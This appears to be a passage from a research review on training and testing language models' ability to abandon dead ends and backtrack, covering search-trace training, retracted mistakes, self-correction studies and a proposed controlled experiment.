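The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison in this group of experiments because they use the same problems and differ only in the starting point. Starting from wrong partial solutions added 3.8 points. The exact cut hardly mattered, since cutting every wrong attempt in half, without measuring success rates, gave 44.3% with much less compute. More data did not always help, as adding the MATH problems that the model had not yet mastered reduced the average to 42.3%.

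Kim and colleagues also tested recovery directly. They took 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong attempts, and measured how far its accuracy fell. They then repeated the test with correct attempts, which should raise accuracy.

| Model | From the start (%) | After 30% of a wrong attempt (%) | After 30% of a correct attempt (%) |
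|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained from wrong partial solutions | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Trained on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |

The model trained from wrong partial solutions lost only 6.5 points after a bad start, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. It also gained less from a good start, and ended up 4.8 points below the untrained model. It apparently became more likely to abandon its current line of reasoning, whether or not that line was sound, which resembles the false alarms in state checking. However, each model continued its own wrong attempts, so some may have had more misleading starts than others.

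The collected failures also became less useful as the model trained. Training longer on the same partial solutions did not improve results further, but when Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the improved model and trained on those, average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 45.0%. The gain is small and comes from one model on one subject, but Pyligent's repeated cycle likewise outperformed a single pass through the collected data.

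Results for the model trained on medium-difficulty problems complicate the case for practising recovery. Its overall accuracy was within half a point of the best model's, but it lost 16.9 points after a bad start, more than the untrained model did. Practice on problems of the right difficulty was enough to raise accuracy, even though the model became worse at recovering from its own mistakes.

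## Training on written search traces

A model can also be trained on the written record of a whole search, including the failed branches. Such a record contains many more dead ends and examples of backtracking than a solution with one planted mistake, but it is long, and the model learns to imitate how the program that wrote it searches. Training on search traces has produced large gains on some puzzles. On others, a model trained without failed branches outperformed one trained on traces, using the same amount of computation to make many separate attempts.

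### Searches as text

In 2024, Gandhi and colleagues wrote searches out as text and called the result Stream of Search. They used Countdown with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. In one problem, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. A solution written without the search has three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The search trace for the same problem lists 30 intermediate states before reaching a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

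Twelve versions of depth-first and breadth-first search generated the traces. They used rough estimates of how close each state was to the target, and discarded states that looked unpromising. This made them miss many solutions. All 500,000 problems had a solution, but only 57% of the traces found one.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained two models from scratch, each with 250 million parameters. The model trained on search traces solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on clean solutions, even though the traces contained only 285,000 correct solutions, against 500,000 in the clean data.

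Training the trace model further on its own successful searches added about 5 points, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches added about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a sample of problems that the original traces had failed to solve, and about 4% of a sample that none of the twelve imitated programs could solve.

One weakness of the comparison with clean solutions is that the trace model could write up to 4,096 tokens per problem, while a clean solution takes only a few lines. The model trained on clean solutions could have made many attempts with the same number of tokens.

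### Mistakes followed by a retraction

Much shorter failures can also help. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, inserted wrong steps into otherwise correct solutions and put a special token right after each one to retract it. Their problems resemble school word problems in which some quantities depend on others. A wrong step starts calculating a quantity before the solution has established the values that quantity depends on.

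They trained models from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. The table shows accuracy on problems with 23 operations, with the question placed before the facts. The error rate is the chance of a wrong step before each correct one.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean solutions | 78.3 |
| Retracted mistakes, error rate 20% | 88.3 |
| Retracted mistakes, error rate 50% | 94.5 |
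| Clean solutions, then a small trainable add-on for retracted mistakes | 59.4–78.3 |
| Clean solutions, then full training on retracted mistakes | 88.6 |

The often-quoted rise from 78% to 94% is accurate, but it comes from one of the hardest tests. On problems no longer than those in training, the model trained on clean solutions already scored above 99%. The comparison was otherwise strict, because both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the model trained on solutions with retracted mistakes saw fewer problems.

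The models made few mistakes even after training on so many. With an error rate of 20% in the training data, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the mistakes being spread across many different wrong steps. Suppose a position has two correct next steps and eight wrong ones. Even at an error rate of 50%, each correct step has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours likely text will usually write a correct step.

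Another experiment added an error detector without changing the model's training. The detector used the model's internal activity to predict whether each quantity was ready to be calculated. It was 99% accurate across all quantities but caught only about 60% of the model's first mistakes. When it flagged an error, a program deleted the sentence and let the model try again. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points, because the detector missed too many errors and retries produced something better only by chance.

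The small add-on in the table was trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model's weights unchanged. At an error rate of 20%, its best version averaged 92.9% across all the tests, only slightly above the 91.8% from clean solutions alone, and the smallest versions did worse. Excluding the wrong steps from the training objective, as Yang and colleagues did, made little difference when a model trained on mistakes from the start. But with the smallest add-on, it raised accuracy from 59.4% to 73.0%, still below the 78.3% from clean solutions alone.

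Real mistakes are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tested fake ones, made by copying a later step of the same solution and then retracting it. These raised accuracy to 88.3% at an error rate of 10% but lowered it to 54.7% at a rate of 50%, perhaps because many of the copied steps were valid where they appeared.

The errors in these experiments are rule violations. A legal but unnecessary calculation adds a line but never makes the answer unreachable, so these problems have no hidden dead ends. The retraction also comes immediately after the error, and the model never has to decide how far to backtrack.

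### One long search or many short attempts

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model in a way that Stream of Search had not. It trained trace models on depth-first search traces and direct models on only the correct path from each trace. For each problem, a trace model wrote one long search, while a direct model wrote many short, independent solutions and solved the problem if any of them was correct.

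They measured compute in arithmetic operations, which penalises long traces. The model processes each new token in relation to all the earlier ones, so part of the compute grows with the square of the length. By their formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens from their 17-million-parameter Countdown model takes about 43% more compute than sixteen attempts of 256 tokens each.

With equal compute, the direct model outperformed the trace model on Countdown at every budget, but the trace model did better on hard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

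Crediting the direct model for any correct attempt is reasonable in both games, because a program can check a solution instantly. When Qin and colleagues instead scored only the direct model's most common answer on Countdown, the model did little better than with a single attempt. This is partly because Countdown problems often have several correct solutions, which split the vote.

### The cost of an imposed order

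The trace model learned from the Countdown traces to search the way the program did. Problems that took the program many wrong attempts tended to take the trace model many as well. The direct model, which had no search order to copy, needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the problems it solved.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained on retracted mistakes rarely make mistakes. A likely explanation is that Ye and colleagues chose their wrong steps at random, so no particular mistake was ever the most probable next step. A depth-first search follows a fixed order, so if that order leads into a bad branch, the training data makes that branch the most probable next step.

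Imitation also put a ceiling on accuracy. The depth-first program solved 57% of its Countdown problems, and making the trace model larger, up to 144 million parameters, didn't help, although the direct model kept improving with size. The trace model did improve in Sudoku, where the ceiling was higher because the program solved about 98% of the puzzles.

Qin and colleagues tried two ways to improve the Countdown model. Mixing 32 search strategies in the training data raised its accuracy, though not to the level of the direct model. Shortening the traces by leaving out the last step of each branch, which the model could do without writing it down, worked better. With the longest outputs, the model trained on shortened traces solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model.

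### Why depth favours a written search

A Countdown game with four numbers lasts three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. Qin and colleagues suspected that this difference in depth explained their results, so they made Countdown deeper by requiring the player to use four numbers to reach an intermediate target, then combine that target with three more numbers to reach the final one. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the trace model overtook it. When they made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, the trace model's lead shrank for models with 38 million parameters, but the result for smaller models was unclear.

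Depth could matter because a search can keep partial progress, while independent attempts start over. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each half of the deeper Countdown game. Independent attempts solve both halves about once in 100 tries. A search that keeps the first half once it is solved needs about ten tries at each half, or 20 in all. This advantage depends on recognising that the first half is solved, which is easy in the deeper Countdown game because the problem includes the intermediate target. In Sudoku, a grid that looks half finished may already be a dead end.

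### What reinforcement learning adds

The order of a search trace matters less if the model can later depart from it. Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models with GRPO on the same problems. The trace model's accuracy at its longest output rose to nearly 70%, compared with 57% for the program it had imitated, and its searches became less like the program's.

After reinforcement learning, the direct model's accuracy on a single attempt rose to about 42%, but its attempts became more alike, so making many of them helped less. The model could already solve the same problems within 64 attempts before this training, which mostly made it solve them more reliably.

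This is a good argument for using search traces to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but a weaker one that they are the best use of computation, because the improved trace model only reached about what the direct model had achieved with many attempts before any reinforcement learning. All of these models were also tiny and had never learned ordinary language.

### How many failures to show

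Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, repeated the sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with ordinary language models, and varied the number of failures in the fine-tuning examples. To make each example, a program found a solution and then inserted a chosen number of wrong branches. After each wrong branch, the example returned to the most recent valid decision and continued correctly.

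The three tasks were Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the model infers a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt, with the best result for each model in bold.

| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | **90.1** | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | **94.1** | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
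| Arc-1D, Llama 3.2 3B | **91.5** | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | **69.7** | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | **59.4** | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6 | **63.0** | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | **28.9** | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | **32.1** | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | **26.9** |

Training examples with no backtracks worked best for Arc-1D, those with one backtrack for Countdown, and those with five or ten for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking in the examples. The Countdown result is the most convincing because it held for all three models and for a newer one, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one backtrack and 35.2% with none.

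The Sudoku figures are much less stable. The smaller Qwen model solved no puzzles with one or ten backtracks, but 28.9% with five. This looks more like failed training runs than a smooth effect of the number of backtracks. For Llama, the difference between five and ten backtracks was only 1.7 points. Three tasks are also too few to establish a rule about difficulty, especially as they differ in many other ways.

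As a baseline, reinforcement learning without any examples brought the smaller Qwen model to 47.9% on Countdown. Training first on clean solutions gave a worse result, while training first on examples containing one backtrack gave a much better one. On Sudoku, reinforcement learning alone failed, and the model never earned more than the 10% of the reward given for correct formatting. Training on examples first produced the initial successes that reinforcement learning could then build on.

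The number of backtracks in the training examples also differs from the number in the trained model's answers. In Cai and colleagues' token counts, the smaller Qwen model used about 796 tokens on Countdown after training on examples with one backtrack, compared with 109 after training on clean solutions. The published example with one backtrack is far shorter than 796 tokens, so reinforcement learning probably taught the model to keep trying. The model trained on clean solutions could have made seven attempts with that many tokens. Cai and colleagues didn't test it with seven attempts, so their Countdown result doesn't contradict that of Qin and colleagues.

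Cai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely worked when they matched each problem with the trace for a different one, so a familiar format is not enough. But a model's own wrong attempts, matched with the right problems, were about as useful as its correct ones on most of the eight tasks.

They also ran a small test on the MATH problems. They had a larger model rewrite worked solutions to include one mistake and a recovery, and trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on the results. It scored 25.7%, compared with 20.8% when trained on the original solutions. The rewriting may also have helped in other ways, such as by explaining the steps more fully, so rewritten solutions without a mistake would have been a better comparison.

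### A search that models could not copy

The strongest negative result is in Patel's *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Patel wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition, then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the programs' steps, written out as text. The model learned four simple tasks almost perfectly, including writing Roman numerals and converting units.

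The model solved few cryptarithms after training on written search traces. In these puzzles, symbols replace the digits in a few example equations. The solver has to work out which digit each symbol stands for, what each operator means and whether the numbers are written backwards, and then complete a new equation. No symbol can be worked out on its own, so the solver must try assignments and reject those that conflict with an example. Patel's program answered 71% of the puzzles, and many of the rest were ambiguous. The model scored between 1% and 7% with eleven designs of written trace, as well as with reinforcement learning and training on its own successes.

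Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's answers to find out what went wrong. The arithmetic was right on 97–100% of lines, depending on the type of line, but the model's decision to keep or drop a candidate followed from that arithmetic only 16–57% of the time. On one line, the model needed a product ending in 4, correctly calculated that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then wrote that nothing matched and dropped the candidate.

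The training method helps explain this. In the training traces, a phrase such as "none matches" appears only when it is true, so the model can learn when the phrase usually appears without learning to check whether it is true. The problem was not visible in the training loss, which fell almost to zero in every run. When Patel wrote out the search, including its failed attempts, the model often repeated the same attempt until it ran out of tokens, much as QwQ did in Word Search.

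Reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from, because the model hardly ever solved a real puzzle. Even with 32 tries per puzzle, it solved only 5 of 40.

Patel then gave the model part of the answer. The model solved 3% of the puzzles with no key to the symbols, 2 of 42 (5%) with half of the key, and 24 of 42 (57%) with the whole key. So it could do most of the remaining work once it no longer had to search. The test doesn't show which part of the search was too hard, because the full key removes the need to judge candidates, remember failures and choose what to try next. The full key also resolves the ambiguity in some puzzles.

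### How far the failure extends

Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, also failed, scoring 1–4% after training on the same traces as Nemotron. But Patel's title claims too much, because the Stream of Search model learned to solve about half of its Countdown problems by written search. Four-number Countdown has at most 3,888 sequences of moves, while Patel puts the number of candidates in a cryptarithm at about 50 billion. A trace within the competition's limit of 7,680 tokens could cover only a tiny fraction of those candidates.

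Patel's experiments partly succeeded on another task, in which the model had to find the rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. Training on handwritten traces gave an accuracy of about 5%, because the traces included the right rule but didn't show how to find it. Training on the model's own correct answers raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8% and reduced the share of answers cut off by the token limit from 18.6% to 0.2%. Evidently, the model learns more easily from searches it has already completed than from searches written for it.

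The competition's winning team avoided most of the cryptarithm search. They calculated in advance which digits and operations could fit each of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, and trained the model to memorise the list. The model then recalled the candidates for one equation and checked them against the others. Patel concludes that models can learn to memorise and verify this way, but not to search. However, the winning method still included a short depth-first search, which suggests that the size of the search matters more than whether there is one.

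Patel's use of LoRA could be part of the problem, since Ye and colleagues found that LoRA did little to teach error correction to a model trained on clean solutions. But Beresnev and colleagues also used a form of LoRA in their Sudoku experiments, where Pyligent succeeded. The two results are compatible because Pyligent used a step-by-step verifier in training and a program that restored earlier states, and its grids were only 4×4. Testing Pyligent on cryptarithms would show whether the verifier and the program are enough for a much larger search.

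### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start with independent attempts because they require no examples of failure. They do require a verifier that can recognize a correct answer and a model that sometimes produces one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. If each has a 0.1% chance, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 attempts.

Separate attempts can also do better than one long attempt because models make poor use of their own history. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched for the best answer with a fixed budget of 48 queries. Splitting the budget among separate runs helped every model on every task, even though one long run could have made all the same queries. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes the opposite case in theory, in which the model learns something from each failure about where the solution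 lies. To do this, the model has to diagnose its failures correctly, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not do in Bolt Unscrew.

Search traces are worth using when a solution takes many dependent steps and the model can keep its early progress. A program must be able to generate the traces, and they must fit in the model's context, which rules out many problems. In Countdown, going from four numbers to five can produce traces of 60,000 tokens. The evidence favours training on short traces with few backtracks and a varied search order, followed by reinforcement learning. The gain should be measured against a model trained without backtracks and given the same computation.

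Targeted recovery examples suit problems that are too long to search in full, provided a verifier can check partial solutions. They work best when they come from the model's own mistakes and a program handles the return to an earlier step. They can also train the model to correct a particular weakness, such as going back too far, without having it copy an entire search.

*SPIRAL* (2026) uses these methods together, training a model to reason at length within each attempt, make several attempts in parallel and combine them into a final answer.

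Search traces could also teach a model to identify unsolvable problems, but only if they come from exhaustive searches or include a valid reason for every skipped branch. The search programs in Stream of Search failed on 43% of problems that had solutions, so a model that learned to answer "unsolvable" whenever such a search failed would often be wrong.

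## Testing whether a trained model changes course

A useful test has to establish whether the model abandons a hopeless state, where it resumes and whether it then succeeds. After any of this training, a model may write "wait" more often and label more problems unsolvable without having become better at leaving dead ends. It can write "wait" before a check that changes nothing, and it can learn when to use the label without searching. Earlier research on self-correction, in which a model revises its own work, ran into many of the same measurement problems.

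### Second attempts without outside help

Several early papers reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on a program that knew the right answer and stopped the review as soon as the model reached it. A user would not have this help. With it, GPT-3.5 went from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Without it, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The models couldn't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so a review could easily change a right answer to a wrong one.

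Huang and colleagues also showed why a revision method should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of responses. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured separately how often a model's second attempt corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of MATH problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. The second attempt corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of problems and spoiled a right one on 15.8%. After supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers, the second attempt was 1.8 points better than the first, mainly because the model spoiled fewer answers. The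 fine-tuned model often left its answer unchanged. It also got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempt while keeping its first close to what it would have written before training. This discourages it from giving its best answer first and then leaving it unchanged. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for progress between them. On MATH, the original model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, while the trained model gained only about 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Because SCoRe always prompts the model to look for an error, the result doesn't show that the model would notice one unprompted.

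### What "wait" is worth

Newer reasoning models check their work unprompted, but most of these checks don't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. After reaching a first answer, the models spent between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens on further reasoning, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Over 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. However, the study counts only reasoning after the first answer, so it misses cases where a model abandons a failed approach before reaching any answer.

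d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in more than a million reasoning traces. They found them in 6.3% of traces, and the changes did not become more common during reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. This comparison is misleading, because about 83% of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and a gap of about 8 points remained after adjusting for the problem. A model may also change strategy because an attempt is already going badly, in which case the change is a symptom of failure and not its cause.

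The word "wait" can still prompt a real correction. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less successful at correcting it when it appeared to be their own. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced this gap by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors but usually didn't without it. They did much worse with mistakes they had really made, catching only 4.3–10.8% when Tsui presented them as a user's.

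A model that can recognise bad reasoning may also fail to escape it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When asked, the larger models could almost always tell that a passage of reasoning was about a different question. But when the researchers inserted such passages into the models' own reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that in 29 of them the model had stopped to re-evaluate at least once. It had only checked details within the irrelevant reasoning and had not noticed that it was answering the wrong question. A test that counted such pauses would have given the model credit for those 29 failures.

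Some studies therefore judge what a correction does. *FoE* (2026) classed 67.1% of the corrections in models' first solutions as true and 32.4% as fake. In later solutions to the same problem, true corrections were no longer the most common kind. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explicitly prompted for deeper reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, which fixed 43 of them. A plain retry would probably have fixed some too, so the benefit of the prompt is how many more cases it fixed than a retry would have.

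### Turning back in a maze

*BODHI* places a model at a dead end and measures the probability that its next move is to turn back, which avoids the problem of interpreting words. Reinforcement learning made this move much more likely than training on clean solutions alone did, but the probability still averaged only 0.169 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.154 for Qwen3-8B across 2,500 maze positions. Choosing at random among the four directions would give 0.25, so reinforcement learning weakened a strong tendency to go forward but did not make the models good at leaving dead ends.

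The models that received reinforcement learning had already been trained on the clean solutions, so they had more training in total. Giving the other models an equal amount of extra supervised training would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of more training. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can choose a return point, since the right response is always to reverse one move.

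Another experiment shows a cost of reinforcement learning. The researchers had both versions of Qwen3-8B solve 500 mazes, sometimes with a program restricting their moves. The table shows the percentage solved:

| Restriction | Clean solutions only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| No moves into walls | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| Steered away from the shortest path | 3.8 | 4.6 |

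Reinforcement learning taught the model to avoid walls but also made its routes less varied. Once a program prevented collisions, the version without reinforcement learning did much better. The only legal move at the end of a blind alley is back, so preventing collisions also forced the model to backtrack. With that help, a model that tries more varied routes has an advantage, because it needs a different route after leaving a dead end.

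For mathematics, the researchers inserted a false step taken from a different problem and checked whether the model still reached the correct answer. All four models kept a larger share of their originally correct answers after reinforcement learning than after distillation, by 4.2 to 29.1 percentage points. The largest difference, for Qwen2.5-32B, is between two separately trained versions of the model. The comparison for Gemma 3 12B is cleaner because reinforcement learning continued from the distilled version. Gemma kept about 38% of its originally correct answers after distillation and 50% after reinforcement learning.

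These false steps are not dead ends, however, so the experiment measures resistance to distraction more than backtracking. In the published example, the model has calculated six of the seven terms it needs to add when an equation about an unrelated quantity appears. It can ignore the equation and calculate the seventh term without undoing anything.

### An undo option

Spatial-Gym, the puzzle environment in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, makes it possible to see each time a model backtracks. The model draws a line across a grid one move at a time, and the line must obey rules such as separating squares of different colours. A program lists the legal moves at each turn. In one version of the test, the model may also retrace its line and try another route.

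All eight models finished the line more often when they could undo moves. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this rate rose from 50% to 88%. But a finished line can still break a rule, and the weaker models that used the option to undo heavily solved only 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points more puzzles. The accuracy of GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model, fell from 16.0% to 10.2% because only about 11% of its finished lines were correct, compared with 19% without the option.

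A likely reason is that the undo option helps with only one kind of dead end. When the model has no legal move forward, the lack of moves shows that it must go back. But if its line has separated two symbols that belong together, it can often continue to the end without any sign of the mistake.

Models also drew shorter lines when they could undo moves. A program that always took the shortest route and ignored most of the rules solved 6.4% of the puzzles, so shorter lines could help models that score below 6.4% and hurt those that score above it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

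Magistral Small, which had the highest rate of backtracking, typically took about 2.2 steps for each step in its final line, compared with 1.2 for GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS 120B failed most of the puzzles, while people solved 98%, so a low ratio isn't always a sign of good planning. Counting backtracks is of little use unless a test also measures how many were necessary and how many led to a solution.

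### Changes of mind that leave no text

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before producing a word. Because the number of passes varied during training, the model's final layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction. This let the researchers see which answer the model would have given after each pass.

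Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and recorded the probability of every option after each of 30 passes. On a question about how to classify starfish, the model first gave the highest probability to "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". They counted a backtrack if one option led for at least three passes in a row, a different option later did the same, and the model ended on that second option. The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and 52% of these switches ended on the right answer.

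Reported accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a switch. This must be a relative difference, because a gap of 34 points would put the other cases at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In the reported breakdown of switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time and another wrong option the remaining 28%. The breakdown therefore includes no switches away from a right answer. Either the model never made that mistake or the breakdown omits it, and judging whether the switches are reliable requires knowing which.

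Someone reading Huginn-0125's output would find no backtracks. Counting phrases such as "wait" can therefore miss real changes of course, as well as include phrases that don't mark one, a limitation that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge in their own method. But Huginn-0125 is a small model with an unusual design, and it only changed its preference among four given answers. It never had to restore an earlier state, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary language models also change course without showing it in their output.

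When the researchers removed the right option, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes. This might help detect unsolvable problems, although a question that is too hard for the model could produce the same pattern.

### A set of tests

No single score covers recognising a dead end, returning and succeeding afterwards. These seven tests, used together, would make it much harder for a model to do well without the skill:

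| Test | What to measure | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Paired problems | Whether the model is right about both a solvable problem and a nearly identical unsolvable one | Always giving the same answer |
| False alarms | How often it calls a solvable problem unsolvable or abandons a state that can still be completed | Better detection through giving up more |
| Restored dead ends | How often it leaves a lost position without a hint | Recognising dead ends only when asked |
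| Return point | How far it lands from the latest state that can still be completed | Going back too little or too far |
| Success after returning | How often the new attempt reaches a solution | Repeating the mistake |
| Unfamiliar tasks | The same scores on types of puzzle absent from training | Relying on cues from familiar puzzles |
| Equal computation | Problems solved for a given amount of computation, compared with independent attempts | Gains from simply writing more |

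The restored dead ends should include some from the model's own failed attempts, since SCoRe's results show that correcting old mistakes differs from correcting new ones. Each dead end should also have a matching position that can still be completed, like the solvable control boards in *LongPuzzleBench*.

A program can score the model's choice of return point by numbering the states on the failed path and subtracting the number of the best return point from the number of the state the model chose. Suppose a solver goes from 3, 3, 8, 8 (state 1) to 8/3, 3, 8 (state 2) and then adds 3 to 8/3. The best return point is state 2, so returning there scores 0 and starting over scores −1. On a longer failed path, a positive score would mean the model had returned to another dead end. Positive and negative errors would cancel out in an average, so a study should report them separately, along with the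 share of exact returns, which Beresnev and colleagues measured for Pyligent.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* uses a related measure, reflection delay, the distance between the first wrong step and the step the model identifies as wrong. In arithmetic and equation-solving tasks with one planted error, Qwen3-4B-Instruct sometimes found the exact step and sometimes pointed to a later one. The researchers asked it to find the error, so the test doesn't show that it would have looked for one by itself.

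The scores for leaving, returning and succeeding also show where recovery breaks down. For a single return, the chance of solving a problem from a dead end is

P(leave the dead end) × P(reach a solvable state, having left) × P(solve it from there)

If these probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the model succeeds 3% of the time. Training that raises the first to 0.9 triples the success rate, but only to 9%. Reporting only the first probability would make the model seem to succeed far more often than it does.

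If the model rarely succeeds after returning to an earlier point, a fresh copy can start from that same point without the failed branch in its context. If the copy does much better, the failed branch in the original model's context is hurting its performance. If the copy does equally badly, the remaining problem may be too hard for the model.

### The missing experiment

Peng and colleagues compared training with and without whole unsolvable problems, and Kim and colleagues compared starting from the beginning with starting from a wrong partial solution. Neither study compared whole unsolvable problems with dead ends midway. A direct test would train three copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each on 10,000 starting positions from puzzles such as Sudoku and the Game of 24:

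| Training set | Positions that can be completed | Other positions | What earns a reward on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable states only | 10,000 | None | Not applicable |
| Dead-end states added | 5,000 | 5,000 dead ends, shown with the moves that led to them | Going back and solving the original problem |
| Unsolvable problems added | 5,000 | 5,000 whole problems with no solution | Answering "unsolvable" |

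The Game of 24 allows an especially close match. The numbers 6, 8, 8 can appear in one set as a dead end reached from 3, 3, 8, 8 and in another as a complete problem. The two examples differ only in their history and in what the model has to do next.

All three copies should first get the same short round of fine-tuning, with a few examples of returning and of answering "unsolvable", so that they can already produce both responses when reinforcement learning begins. A wrong "unsolvable" should earn a reward of 0, like any other wrong answer. A penalty would teach the copy trained on solvable states never to use the label, as happened with Qwen3-1.7B in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. The three runs should also use the same total number of tokens, since attempts that begin at a dead end are likely to be longer. A fourth run on only the 5,000 shared solvable positions would show what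 each set of additional positions contributes.

The tests should start both from the beginning of a problem and from saved attempts that have already reached a dead end. Training on dead ends could teach a model to avoid them without making it better at backing out of them. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on reasoning that stopped after either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer, with 28 million tokens in each set. The longer reasoning raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average, but 3.75 of these came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

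The most informative outcomes, compared with training on solvable states only, would be:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Adding unsolvable problems leads to more solutions from restored dead ends | Supports the hypothesis that learning to judge whole problems improves backtracking |
| Only adding dead-end states does so | Practice at dead ends helps, but learning to judge whole problems does not transfer |
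| Adding unsolvable problems improves only the labelling of whole problems | Counts against transfer to backtracking |
| Either addition helps from the beginning of a problem but not from dead ends | Better planning, with no evidence of better recovery |
| Neither addition helps once computation is equal | Counts against using such data in place of more solvable states |

A positive result would count only if the benefit outweighed any rise in false alarms. It should also hold on a type of puzzle that none of the copies had trained on. That puzzle must contain real dead ends, which rules out the 8-Puzzle, where every move can be undone.

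The experiment would need to be fairly large. With 500 independent test positions and a success rate near 50%, chance could easily produce a gap of six points between two equally good models. With 2,000 positions, that gap falls to about three points. Peng and colleagues found that adding unsolvable problems changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable problems by less than three points in either direction, so even 2,000 positions might not be enough to detect an effect that small. Each training set would also need several training runs, because two models trained on identical data can differ by a few points.
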